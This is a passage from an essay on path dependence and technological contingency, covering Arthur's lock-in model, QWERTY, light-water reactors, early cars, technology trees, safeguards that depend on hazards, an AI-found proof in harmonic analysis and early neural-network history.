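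Clancy took up the subject to learn how well policies that try to redirect innovation should work. He points out that the answer also bears on how much remains to be discovered. If path dependence is weak, people are already exploring most of the possibilities, and extra research will mainly duplicate their work. If it is strong, nobody is looking for some worthwhile technologies, and paying people to look in unusual places should produce things that would not otherwise have appeared for a long time.

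### Whether small accidents add up

A determinist could accept every result above and reply that small accidents cancel out across a whole economy. On this view, one subfield loses a star scientist and changes course, another gains one, and medicine as a whole advances at much the same rate. This objection is reasonable, and whether it succeeds depends on how long the effects of accidents last.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology takes 25 stages of work, each lasting four years on average with a standard deviation of one year. The average total is 100 years. If delays at different stages are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only 5 years, because fast stages offset slow ones. If a delay or head start in the first stage repeats in every later stage, the standard deviation is 25 years, even though each stage varies by the same amount as before.

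The experiments give little information about how long the effects last. Azoulay and colleagues plotted the ten years after a scientist's death, and the newcomers' share of the work kept growing throughout. The students in Montpellier were stuck on one path for the second half of a half-hour game, and they had no factories, training or customers tying them to it.

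## Path dependence and lock-in in economic history

Factories, trained workers and customers can turn path dependence into lock-in, where a technology's lead is so large that rivals can no longer displace it at acceptable cost. Barnett and colleagues think that a problem often has only one efficient solution. If lock-in is common, people may often settle on an inefficient one instead.

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard account of lock-in, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in its published successor, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The account depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more worthwhile as more people use it.

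One source of increasing returns is learning by use. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once engineers could study them in flight. Another is the network effect, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people own one. Compatible equipment and skills have a similar effect. Drivers want a car that local garages can fuel and repair, and AI researchers favour methods that run well on the chips they can buy. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first.

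### Arthur's model

Arthur imagines a long line of people who must each replace an outdated machine with either technology A or technology B. Nobody owns or promotes either one. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person picks whichever is worth more to them at the time and keeps it.

For somebody who naturally prefers B, technology A is worth a + s·n_A and technology B is worth b + s·n_B. Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of past users, s is the benefit each past user adds, and b − a is the strength of the natural preference. This person chooses A once

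n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b − a is 10 and s is 2. People who prefer B then choose A once A leads by more than 5 users. If people who prefer A are just as attached to it, they choose B once B leads by more than 5. Between these limits, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. Once either technology leads by 6, everyone who arrives afterwards chooses it. Starting from a tie, reaching that lead takes 36 arrivals on average.

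| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Subsidy needed to win a B-lover back to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 3 | 75% | none |
| 5 | 92% | none |
| 6 | 100% | more than 2 |
| 20 | 100% | more than 30 |
| 60 | 100% | more than 110 |

If A starts with a lead of d, its chance of winning is (d + 6)/12, so a lead of 3 raises that chance from 50 to 75 per cent. A government that favoured A could create that lead by paying the first three people to choose it. Even if all three preferred B, this would cost only a little over 24 (10, then 8, then 6). Undoing a lead of 60 would cost far more, about 3,600 if the two types arrived in equal numbers, because the government would have to pay everyone who arrived to choose B until the lead fell to 5.

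Arthur therefore advises governments that favour one technology to tilt the process towards it at the outset. But he recognised that nobody can be sure at that stage how good each technology will eventually become.

Preferences as well as chance affect the outcome in the model. If people who prefer A value it 30 more than B, rather than 10 more, they keep choosing it until B leads by 16 users, and A wins from a level start about 73 per cent of the time. But a technology with strong early supporters may still be the worse one in the long run. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 plus 1 for each past user, while B is worth 4 plus 3 for each past user. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B never gets a user. By the twenty-first person, A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 64 if the previous twenty had chosen it.

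These results depend on returns continuing to increase. With diminishing returns, people switch to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market. The technologies can also share the market if the benefits of extra users level off.

Arthur also assumes that buyers cannot wait and do not think about what later buyers will do. Nobody owns the technologies in his model, so no firm can sell B at a loss for a few years to profit later. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, Arthur's most persistent critics, think that firms that owned a technology would usually do this. But buyers' expectations can also speed up lock-in, because people who expect A to win will choose it before it has much of a lead.

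### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. In Sholes's machine, metal typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see it. If two bars jammed, the machine could print the same letter repeatedly until someone lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order to reduce jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the last adjustments to the layout.

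At the start of the 1880s Americans had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other makers were selling designs without typebars, which could not suffer typebar jams. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard that put the letters DHIATENSOR in a single row. Those ten letters can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY.

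David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington machines. Employers wanted the keyboard that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence that the system was wrong came from a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

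Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's design. *Typing Errors* (1996), their shorter version for *Reason* magazine, examines a Navy study of the two keyboards. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen given extra training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the Navy report used the first and last scores for the Dvorak group and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak also owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on this kind of study and, according to a later investigator, ran the experiment himself.

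Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had beaten real competitors. One was the Caligraph, which had a different keyboard and on which Thomas Osborne typed 179 words in a minute in 1889.

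These findings weaken David's claim about cost much more than his claim about history. Neil Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, notes that three of the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. In an ordinary market an advantage of that size should win, so something must be protecting QWERTY. Strong's result suggests that QWERTY is protected because a slightly better keyboard may not be worth learning for an adult who already knows another one.

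In a later paper, *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay considers whether Sholes's choice was an accident at all. Neighbouring type bars were the most likely to jam, so Sholes needed them to carry letters that rarely occur together in English. Kay tested three keyboards on *A Tale of Two Cities*, assuming a Remington mechanism for each. A typist would strike neighbouring bars in succession about once in 860 words with QWERTY, once in 27 with Dvorak's layout and once in 14 with an alphabetical layout. Kay had already published *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* in 2013.

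Kay's figures are strong evidence that QWERTY was a good answer to the problem of jamming, but not that it was the only good one. Remington moved the letters C, X and M after 1873, and Kay shows that the French, German and Italian versions were sensible adaptations to the letter pairs of those languages. If history were rerun from Sholes's typebars, the resulting keyboard would probably still separate common pairs, though not necessarily in the QWERTY order. The most contingent part of this history was which mechanism came first. If the first successful typewriter had carried its letters on a wheel or sleeve, as some rivals did, there would have been no reason to separate common pairs.

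Laboratory tests have favoured the critics. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of them inferior. According to Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, the players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs, even when it had a substantial head start. In a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan concluded that lock-in to a worse product is mainly a theorists' worry, with hardly any examples in real markets. However, the experimenters had decided in advance which platform was better. In the numerical example above, B becomes worth more only after many people have used it, so nobody can see beforehand that it would be the better choice.

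### Nuclear reactors

Reactors are a better example of this problem because engineers improve a design by building it. A reactor usually needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant to carry away the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium. Reactors moderated by graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium.

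More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use light water. The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argued that light-water reactors came to dominate despite being inferior to other designs, mainly because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. A submarine needs a small reactor, and Admiral Hyman Rickover's programme chose pressurised water for the *Nautilus*, which put to sea in 1955. The Navy cooled the reactor in its next nuclear submarine with liquid sodium, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after leaks. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it adapted a reactor that the Navy had been planning for an aircraft carrier. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

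Light water's lead then grew as Arthur's model predicts. The United States offered European buyers loans and enriched fuel. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but gained orders and experience. France, which had built its own gas-cooled graphite reactors, switched to light water at the end of the decade. Cowan argued that light water was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready to compete.

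The Navy chose a compact reactor deliberately. The choice was an accident only in relation to power stations, whose owners had little use for compactness. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), David observes that in the cases of reactors, keyboards and video recorders, the people who started the process had sensible reasons for what they did but were not thinking about the larger system that others would build around it.

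Two facts make the American Navy's role look less decisive. The Soviet Union, which had its own submarines and enrichment plants, also developed pressurised-water power reactors. And the United States already had enrichment plants left over from making bombs, so light water's main drawback, its need for enriched uranium, hardly mattered there. Canada had no enrichment plants and stayed with heavy water, which it still uses. The plants countries already had seem to have affected their choice of reactor at least as much as who happened to start first.

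It is also uncertain whether light water was inferior. Dungeness B, the first station Britain ordered in its second generation of gas-cooled reactors, took about eighteen years to produce electricity. Defenders of the design could say that engineers had too little practice with it, which is Cowan's point. But that also means nobody can observe how well a neglected design would have performed after as many orders as light water received.

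### Early electric and petrol cars

Around 1900, American factories built more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol cars. Electric cars were quiet and easy to start, whereas drivers had to crank petrol cars by hand. But the lead batteries in electric cars were heavy and limited their range to a few tens of miles, and few places outside cities had electricity to recharge them.

Arthur thinks petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol and increased its lead. He cites a 1970 NASA study, which found that a steam car could weigh about the same as an ordinary car and cost no more in fuel. However, production figures show petrol still behind a few years later, which is hard to reconcile with his dates. The NASA study also compared the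 cars only on paper, and Arthur himself advised caution about engineering claims.

*The Role of Energy Infrastructure in Shaping Early Adoption of Electric and Gasoline Cars* (Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen, 2021) gives a more systematic explanation of why American manufacturers chose petrol over electric cars. It concludes that poor infrastructure was a main reason, and that electric cars might have won if power grids had spread fifteen or twenty years earlier. On this account, the outcome was contingent on whether the motor industry or rural power lines came first, which no single inventor or company could have changed.

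Later events widened petrol's lead. Ford's mass production made the Model T cheap, and from 1912 an electric starter removed the need for the crank. Filling stations and mechanics spread with the cars. Petrol's lock-in lasted for most of a century, until better batteries and government support brought electric cars back. In 2024 they made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide.

### Whether lock-in is inefficient

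In *Path Dependence* (1998), an encyclopaedia entry, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees:

- First degree: an early choice persists and does no harm. A factory chooses a power system with its long-term effects in mind and keeps it for decades.
- Second degree: people regret the choice later, but they could not have known better at the time.
- Third degree: people are on an inferior path, and some feasible arrangement could have recognised and achieved a better one, at a cost worth paying.

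They accept that the first two are common, since anything durable produces them. Only the third is a market failure, and they know of no convincing case in private markets. The economist Dick Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, adds that it is not enough for somebody at the time to have known of a better design. Some other institution would have had to do a better job of choosing the standard.

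David replies that path dependence is a property of a process that cannot escape the effects of its own history, and that whether the result is inefficient is a separate question. He also objects that the third degree is almost impossible by definition. If everyone would gain by moving, even after paying all the costs of organising the move, sensible people would already have moved. The cost of changing can keep people where they are, and some of that cost might have been avoidable earlier. People also patch up bad choices before they become disastrous, so the damage appears as ordinary spending on repairs.

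David is right that the degrees measure harm and not the influence of history. If a country drives on the left because of how a few early drivers behaved, the outcome is contingent even though the right would have been just as good. But the critics fairly complain that his original article called QWERTY the wrong system and relied on the Navy's figures. On the evidence so far, the keyboard does very little harm. The reactor and car cases could be more harmful, but they look more like choices that people later regretted than ones a wiser authority would have avoided in 1955 or 1905.

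David recommends delaying commitments that are hard to reverse until people know more, and paying for the information that would help them choose, rather than having governments pick winners. The drawback is that people have to wait for the benefits of a common standard. In Arthur's terms, the time for these measures is before one technology has its lead of 6.

### Rival forms of one capability

In all three histories, several groups provided the same capability in different ways at about the same time. The Soviet Union connected a small graphite-moderated, water-cooled reactor to its grid in 1954. Britain opened a gas-cooled graphite station in 1956, and the American light-water plant followed in 1957. If any one of these designs had never existed, nuclear electricity would have come within a few years anyway. Typewriters did not depend on Sholes, and steam, electric and petrol cars were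 all on sale before petrol cars came to dominate. These histories therefore show mostly that the form of a technology was contingent. They give little reason to doubt that the capability would arrive, or even that it would arrive at about that time.

This pattern results partly from how economists choose cases. A race between designs can begin only when at least two groups are close to success, so studies of these races leave out capabilities that one person found by luck or that nobody pursued.

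The form a technology takes can still matter a lot. Reactors that run on natural uranium do not need enrichment plants to supply their fuel, but they can be a convenient source of plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied. Petrol cars filled cities with exhaust fumes that electric cars would not have produced there.

The form of a technology that wins also affects which later technologies attract money. Once petrol cars had won, car makers had much less reason to pay for better batteries, and the lithium-ion battery reached the market in 1991 in portable electronics. Petrol's victory may have delayed it, but only to a limited extent, because it depends on electrode materials that chemists discovered in the 1970s and 1980s. More spending by car makers could not have produced one in 1910.

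## How prerequisites limit reordering

Prerequisites rule out only some of the orders in which technologies could arrive. Limits like the one that kept lithium-ion batteries out of reach in 1910 are the strongest reason to think that the order must be roughly fixed, but people can easily mistake the route they happened to take for the only one available.

### What a technology tree rules out

In mathematical terms, a technology tree is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every link between technologies points one way and no chain of links leads back to its start. If every link is a true prerequisite, an order of invention is possible as long as no technology comes before something it depends on. The table counts the possible orders for ten imaginary technologies:

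| Links among the ten technologies | Number of links | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,628,800 |
| Five separate pairs | 5 | 113,400 |
| Two separate chains of five | 8 | 252 |
| One technology that the other nine all need | 9 | 362,880 |
| One chain of ten | 9 | 1 |

The last row, where each step needs the one before, is Heilbroner's single "grand avenue" of advance. The row above it has just as many prerequisite links, but once people had the first technology, they could pursue the other nine in any order. How much the order can vary therefore depends less on the number of links than on their arrangement.

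Étienne Fortier-Dubois has been trying to draw the real graph. When he described it in Asterisk in 2025, it had over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and over 1,700 links. He worked by hand, mainly from Wikipedia, adding a link wherever he found that an invention was an improvement, application or consequence of an earlier one. He generally included a technology if it had its own Wikipedia page and gave people a new capability, and he dated most technologies to their first practical version.

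Parts of this tree look like the fourth row of the table. The Geissler tube, a glass tube of glowing gas that was a curiosity in the 1850s, led to neon lighting, fluorescent lighting, X-rays and the thermionic diode, from which electronics grew. Those links alone would have allowed the four to appear in any order.

Even a perfect prerequisite graph would give only the earliest point at which each technology could arrive. People can leave something unmade long after its prerequisites exist, as they did with the wheelbarrow and the hourglass.

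### Descent is not necessity

Fortier-Dubois's links record who built on what, not what an inventor needed. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of Colt's handgun for a camera that took pictures in quick succession. His camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the film camera from Edison's laboratory. Cinema does descend from the revolver in this sense, but a society without handguns could still have made films.

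Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is a similar case. In 2004 physicists isolated it by peeling layers off graphite with sticky tape, so Scotch tape (1930) is one of the inventions that led to it. But people have since grown graphene on hot metal, without tape. Weather forecasting needed the telegraph much more than graphene needed tape, because messages carried by land or sea travelled more slowly than the weather. Even so, radio would also have given forecasters the fast messages they needed.

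When several people invented the same thing, Fortier-Dubois usually included only the first in the tree, to avoid clutter. This is sensible for a history, but it omits the other routes to an invention, which someone studying other possible orders would most want to see.

For that purpose we have to sort prerequisites by what happens without them:

- Strict prerequisites have no replacement. Nobody can run a fission reactor without fissile material.
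- Substitutes are alternatives, any one of which is enough, like the different moderators that reactors use.
- Prerequisites of cost make a technology affordable rather than possible. Chemists could make aluminium in the 1820s, but it stayed expensive until Hall and Héroult's process, which relied on cheap electricity from dynamos.

Suppose technology C depends on A and B. If C needs both, only two of the six possible orders remain. If either is enough, four remain. If A and B merely make C cheaper, all six remain, but developing C early costs more. Anyone who mistakes substitutes for strict prerequisites will therefore count half as many possible orders as there were.

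Some prerequisites only make a technology cheaper, and governments have sometimes paid to go without them. During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium partly by electromagnetic separation, a method so expensive that the country largely abandoned it soon afterwards. Advanced chips are partly this kind of prerequisite for AI, since developers can train models on weaker chips at greater expense.

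### Which component to get first

Where prerequisites allow several orders, some still bring benefits sooner than others. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) studies this by treating innovation as the collection of components. People can collect components in any order, and they can make a product once they have all its components. A component's usefulness is the number of products they can make that contain it.

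They found that a component's usefulness depends on what else people already have. Someone with few ingredients can make more recipes with cocoa than with cayenne, but someone with many can make more with cayenne. Cayenne recipes have 10.6 ingredients on average and cocoa recipes 7.2, so a cook with few ingredients is more likely to be missing something for a cayenne recipe. Fink and his co-authors call the point where one component overtakes another in usefulness a crossover.

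Their main result explains when crossovers happen. Take the products that contain a given component and have c components in total. If a collection grows from n components to n′, the average number of these products that people can make grows by a factor of about

(n′/n)^(c − 1).

If a cook has three times as many ingredients, the number of two-ingredient recipes with cayenne that the cook can make triples on average, and the number of three-ingredient ones grows ninefold. Components used mainly in complicated products are therefore useful in few products at first, but catch up as other components become available.

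The team compared two ways of choosing the next component. A short-sighted strategy takes whichever is most useful now, and a far-sighted one takes whichever will be most useful later.

| | Language | Cooking | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 79,258 English words | 56,498 recipes | 1,158 software products |
| Components | 26 letters | 381 ingredients | 993 development tools |
| Crossovers | few | some | many |
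| Early result | almost no difference | short-sighted ahead by a factor of 2 | short-sighted ahead by a factor of about 10 |
| Later result | almost no difference | far-sighted ahead by a factor of 2 | far-sighted well ahead |

A cook who acquires all 381 ingredients, in any order, can make all 56,498 recipes. The order determines only which recipes the cook can make before then. This is close to Bostrom's picture, in which technology reaches completion without a fixed order.

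The far-sighted strategy requires a forecast, and forecasting is fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) used a kitchen with 127 ingredients to predict how useful cayenne and cocoa would be in the full kitchen. In the smaller kitchen, people could make 43 recipes with cayenne and 89 with cocoa. The predictions for the full kitchen were 3,569 for cayenne and 1,485 for cocoa, and the true figures are 7,950 and 4,801. They correctly predicted that cayenne would overtake cocoa, but both numbers were much too low. A single cayenne recipe with eight ingredients contributes 2,187 of the 3,569, because tripling the kitchen multiplies it by 3 to the power of 7. Without that recipe, they would have predicted that cocoa would stay ahead.

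This model has no prerequisites among components, and it counts every product equally. Somebody trying to steer technology would need to count protective and dangerous products separately and look for components that help mostly with the protective ones. They would also need patience. Fink and colleagues think start-ups are wise to be short-sighted, because they cannot survive a long wait for returns. So under strong competition, companies may all collect components in much the same short-sighted order.

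In *Stylized innovation* (2018), the physicist Paul Kinsler studied when the order of discovery matters, using computer-generated dictionaries whose words became available as people discovered new symbols. If all words had the same length, it made little difference whether people found the most common symbols first or found symbols at random. The order made a large difference when most new words extended existing ones. The earliest symbols appeared in a large share of those words, so somebody who found one of them late gained many words at once. Technology is more like this second case, since most inventions build on earlier ones.

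### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman called the set of things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". He used the idea to explain the growing diversity of life. The economist Roger Koppl, Kauffman and others later turned it into a theory of technology, in which people make new goods by modifying or combining old ones. In their equation, the number of types of goods M changes from one period to the next as

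M(next) = M + P × [α₁ × (number of single goods) + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + …].

Each α is the share of combinations of a given size that are plausible, and P is the chance that a plausible combination produces a valuable new good in a given period.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods, so the equation produces a long stagnation and then an explosion. As an invented example, suppose only pairs matter, an economy starts with 10 goods, and one pair in 5,000 yields a new good each period. The economy takes about 540 periods to reach 20 goods, about 410 more to reach 100, and about 90 more to reach 1,000. Koppl and his co-authors think the Industrial Revolution was an explosion of this kind and call it inevitable.

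The economist Arthur Diamond (2026) objects in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* that the theory leaves out human choice because it treats P and the α's as constant. He argues that they depend on laws, funding, access to science and the persistence of individual inventors. Koppl and his co-authors grant that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China. Diamond adds that the theory cannot explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England.

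The numerical example partly supports both sides. If one pair in 2,500 yields a new good, instead of one in 5,000, all those waiting times halve. The explosion still comes at any rate above zero, but its date depends heavily on the rate, and a society that kept the rate at zero would never have one. The equation counts goods without distinguishing between them, so it can't show the order in which they appear.

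Diamond is less convincing when he argues that exceptional people leap beyond the adjacent possible. One of his examples is Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission. But Szilard could not build a reactor until other people had discovered fission and he and his colleagues had obtained enough pure uranium and graphite.

Patents give a sense of how large the adjacent possible is. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) tracked the technology codes that the US patent office attaches to inventions. The office has added new codes much more slowly over time, but the number of possible combinations has kept growing, and inventors have used only a small part of them. With 1,000 codes, there are about 166 million possible groups of three, though most are probably useless.

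Other researchers have used patents to predict how fast fields will advance. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) used citations to map which fields draw on which, and found that growth in the fields a technology draws on helped predict its own later patenting. *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) likewise improved its forecasts by including such links. Neither result proves that one field's progress causes another's, because fields that cite each other may also share customers and funders. If the links are causal, funders could slow a dangerous technology by slowing the fields it draws on. But this would often also slow technologies that protect against it, since both may draw on the same fields.

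### When the safeguard needs the hazard

Differential technological development is hardest when a protective technology depends on the dangerous one. In the earlier illustration, a hazard needed 100 units of research and its safeguard needed 150. Each received 10 units a year, so the safeguard arrived five years after the hazard. Now suppose researchers cannot start the safeguard's last 50 units until the hazard exists.

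| Units moved to the safeguard each year | Hazard arrives (year) | Safeguard arrives (year) | Years unprotected | Years unprotected if neither depends on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 0 |

Moving money can no longer reverse the order. With a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each unprotected year, moving 4 units a year cuts the total chance from about 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If neither technology depended on the other, the same shift would have removed the danger altogether.

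The timing of the spending matters. If funders move 4 units a year, the safeguard's researchers finish all the work they can do in advance by about year 7, then wait more than nine years for the hazard. If funders saved the money during that wait, they would have about 133 units. If they could usefully spend 50 units in the first year after the hazard arrived, the unprotected period would last one year instead of 3.6.

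Researchers might need only a partial version of the hazard to finish the safeguard. Suppose they can start the last 50 units of safeguard work once the hazard is 60 per cent complete. If funders move 4 units a year from the hazard to the safeguard, the hazard reaches 60 per cent in year 10. The safeguard then arrives in year 13.6 and the hazard in year 16.7, so funders can again reverse the order.

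A claim that a safeguard needs the hazard first should specify how much of the work needs it and how complete the hazard has to be. Some of the work on a vaccine, for example, can be done before the disease appears. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome. Earlier research on the related coronavirus that causes MERS had already shown how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine relies on. Only the final trial depended on the new virus spreading, because researchers had to compare how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fell ill.

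Drago's example of cyberdefence is similar. Programming languages that prevent common memory errors, for instance, block many attacks that nobody has yet tried. AI developers claim a stronger dependence. Anthropic has argued that some safety problems may appear only in highly capable models, so researchers need such models to study them.

To test whether a safeguard needs the hazard to exist first, researchers can list the tasks that make up the safeguard. They can then ask whether each task needs the full hazard, a weaker version, a related one or only theory. They can also look for precedents, since one case where the protection came first shows that it did not strictly need the hazard. Enrico Fermi's team, for example, built control rods into the first nuclear reactor in 1942 before starting it.

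A safeguard's late arrival is weak evidence that it depended on earlier advances. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons only in the early 1960s, more than fifteen years after Hiroshima. Engineers knew how to make coded locks long before the bomb, so the delay was probably due more to priorities than to missing knowledge.

### A proof that skipped the expected steps

Experts can be wrong about which steps have to come first, and mathematics recently provided a clear test. Four famous conjectures in harmonic analysis, the study of how to build functions out of waves, form a chain in which each one implies the next:

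- Local smoothing: a wave may focus very sharply at one moment, but on average over time it does so much less.
- Bochner-Riesz: people can rebuild a function from its component waves, by a suitable method, without small errors blowing up.
- Restriction: part of a function's wave components, those lying on certain curved surfaces, still carries useful information about the function.
- Kakeya: a set containing a needle pointing in every direction may have no volume, but it must be large by another measure, its dimension.

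In 2023, Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* described the order in which mathematicians expected to prove four related conjectures. Kakeya was at the bottom, and proving it would not settle the others but would give important insights into how to approach them. Local smoothing, the hardest, was at the top. The two-dimensional cases had followed this order, with the lower three conjectures solved three decades before Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing. In 2025, Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which also fitted the expected order.

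On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the top conjecture in every dimension, and all the others followed from it. Within a day the proof was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematicians had not proved Kakeya in four or more dimensions, but it now followed from the harder result.

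The logical links had always allowed this. Local smoothing implies Kakeya, so the only impossible order was for Kakeya to remain open after somebody had proved local smoothing. People expected to prove Kakeya first because they judged it easier, and it was easy to mistake that judgement for a prerequisite.

Logically, the proof also depends little on earlier partial results. The mathematician Xiangyu Wang (2026) presents them as background and for comparison in *OpenAI's Proof of the Local Smoothing Conjecture*. Earlier researchers had split a wave into pieces travelling in different directions and worked from one scale to the next, losing a little information at each step. OpenAI's models instead constructed a conserved quantity that tracks how the pieces interfere. They then used a quaternionic Monge-Ampère equation, which prescribes a kind of combined curvature, to turn this quantity into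 an energy. This let them bound the wave's energy at later times by its energy at the start, covering all the intermediate scales in one comparison.

This argument had different prerequisites. Xiangyu Wang traces its central mechanism to Denis Serre's work on a related inequality, and its method for solving the equation to Caffarelli, Nirenberg and Spruck. The partial results were substitutes in the sense above, one of several routes.

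They may still have helped the models find the proof. The models had presumably learned from the literature on these conjectures, and Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warn in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's mathematical write-ups can have incomplete citations. A formal proof lets us list every result the argument uses, but not everything that led somebody to think of it.

Mathematicians also don't need iron cylinders or pure graphite, so they can probably skip steps more freely than engineers can. But skipping a step can delay other discoveries. Thomas Wolff introduced a method called decoupling in 1999 while trying to prove local smoothing, and other mathematicians have since used it for major results in number theory, such as counting the ways to write a whole number as a sum of squares or cubes. If somebody had found the 2026 proof first, Wolff would have had less reason to develop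 decoupling, and those results might have come later.

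## How neural networks came to dominate AI

Almost all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, including the models that proved the local smoothing conjecture. But for much of the period from 1958 to 2012, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end and worked on other approaches. This makes the period a good test of contingency, because we can ask what would have happened if the few who persisted had given up.

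A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. To train the network, researchers show it examples, compare its output with the right answer, and change the weights to reduce the error. Backpropagation works out how to change them by using the chain rule of calculus to trace the error back from the output, layer by layer, to every weight. This takes about as much calculation as running the network a few times. Testing the weights one by one would take 60 million runs for a network with 60 million weights.

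### The perceptron controversy

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described an early neural network called the perceptron, and his team then built one that filled a room. According to Yuxi Liu's essay on the *backstory of backpropagation*, it had 400 light sensors with fixed, random connections to a middle layer. The machine learned only by adjusting the weights between the middle layer and the output. Each unit produced a 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold, and a 0 otherwise.

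A unit like this cannot learn some simple rules, such as "switch on if exactly one of two inputs is on". Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

Two layers of adjustable weights can handle this rule, but American researchers in the 1960s had no good way to train both. Bernard Widrow, whose Stanford team spent years on the problem, recalled that they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. If a unit jumps straight from 0 to 1, a small change usually has no effect. The researchers only needed units with a smooth curve instead of a jump. Liu attributes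 the failure to try this mostly to bad luck, and partly to a belief that real neurons either fire or do not.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, in which they proved strict limits on networks with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with many of those involved, found that the field was already in trouble before the book that is often said to have killed it. Widrow had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had switched to robotics after its money ran out in 1966.

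Rosenblatt carried on with little money. The US Office of Naval Research typically gave $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or millions. ARPA preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as symbols and rules. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, still hoping to build a perceptron that could see, hear and speak.

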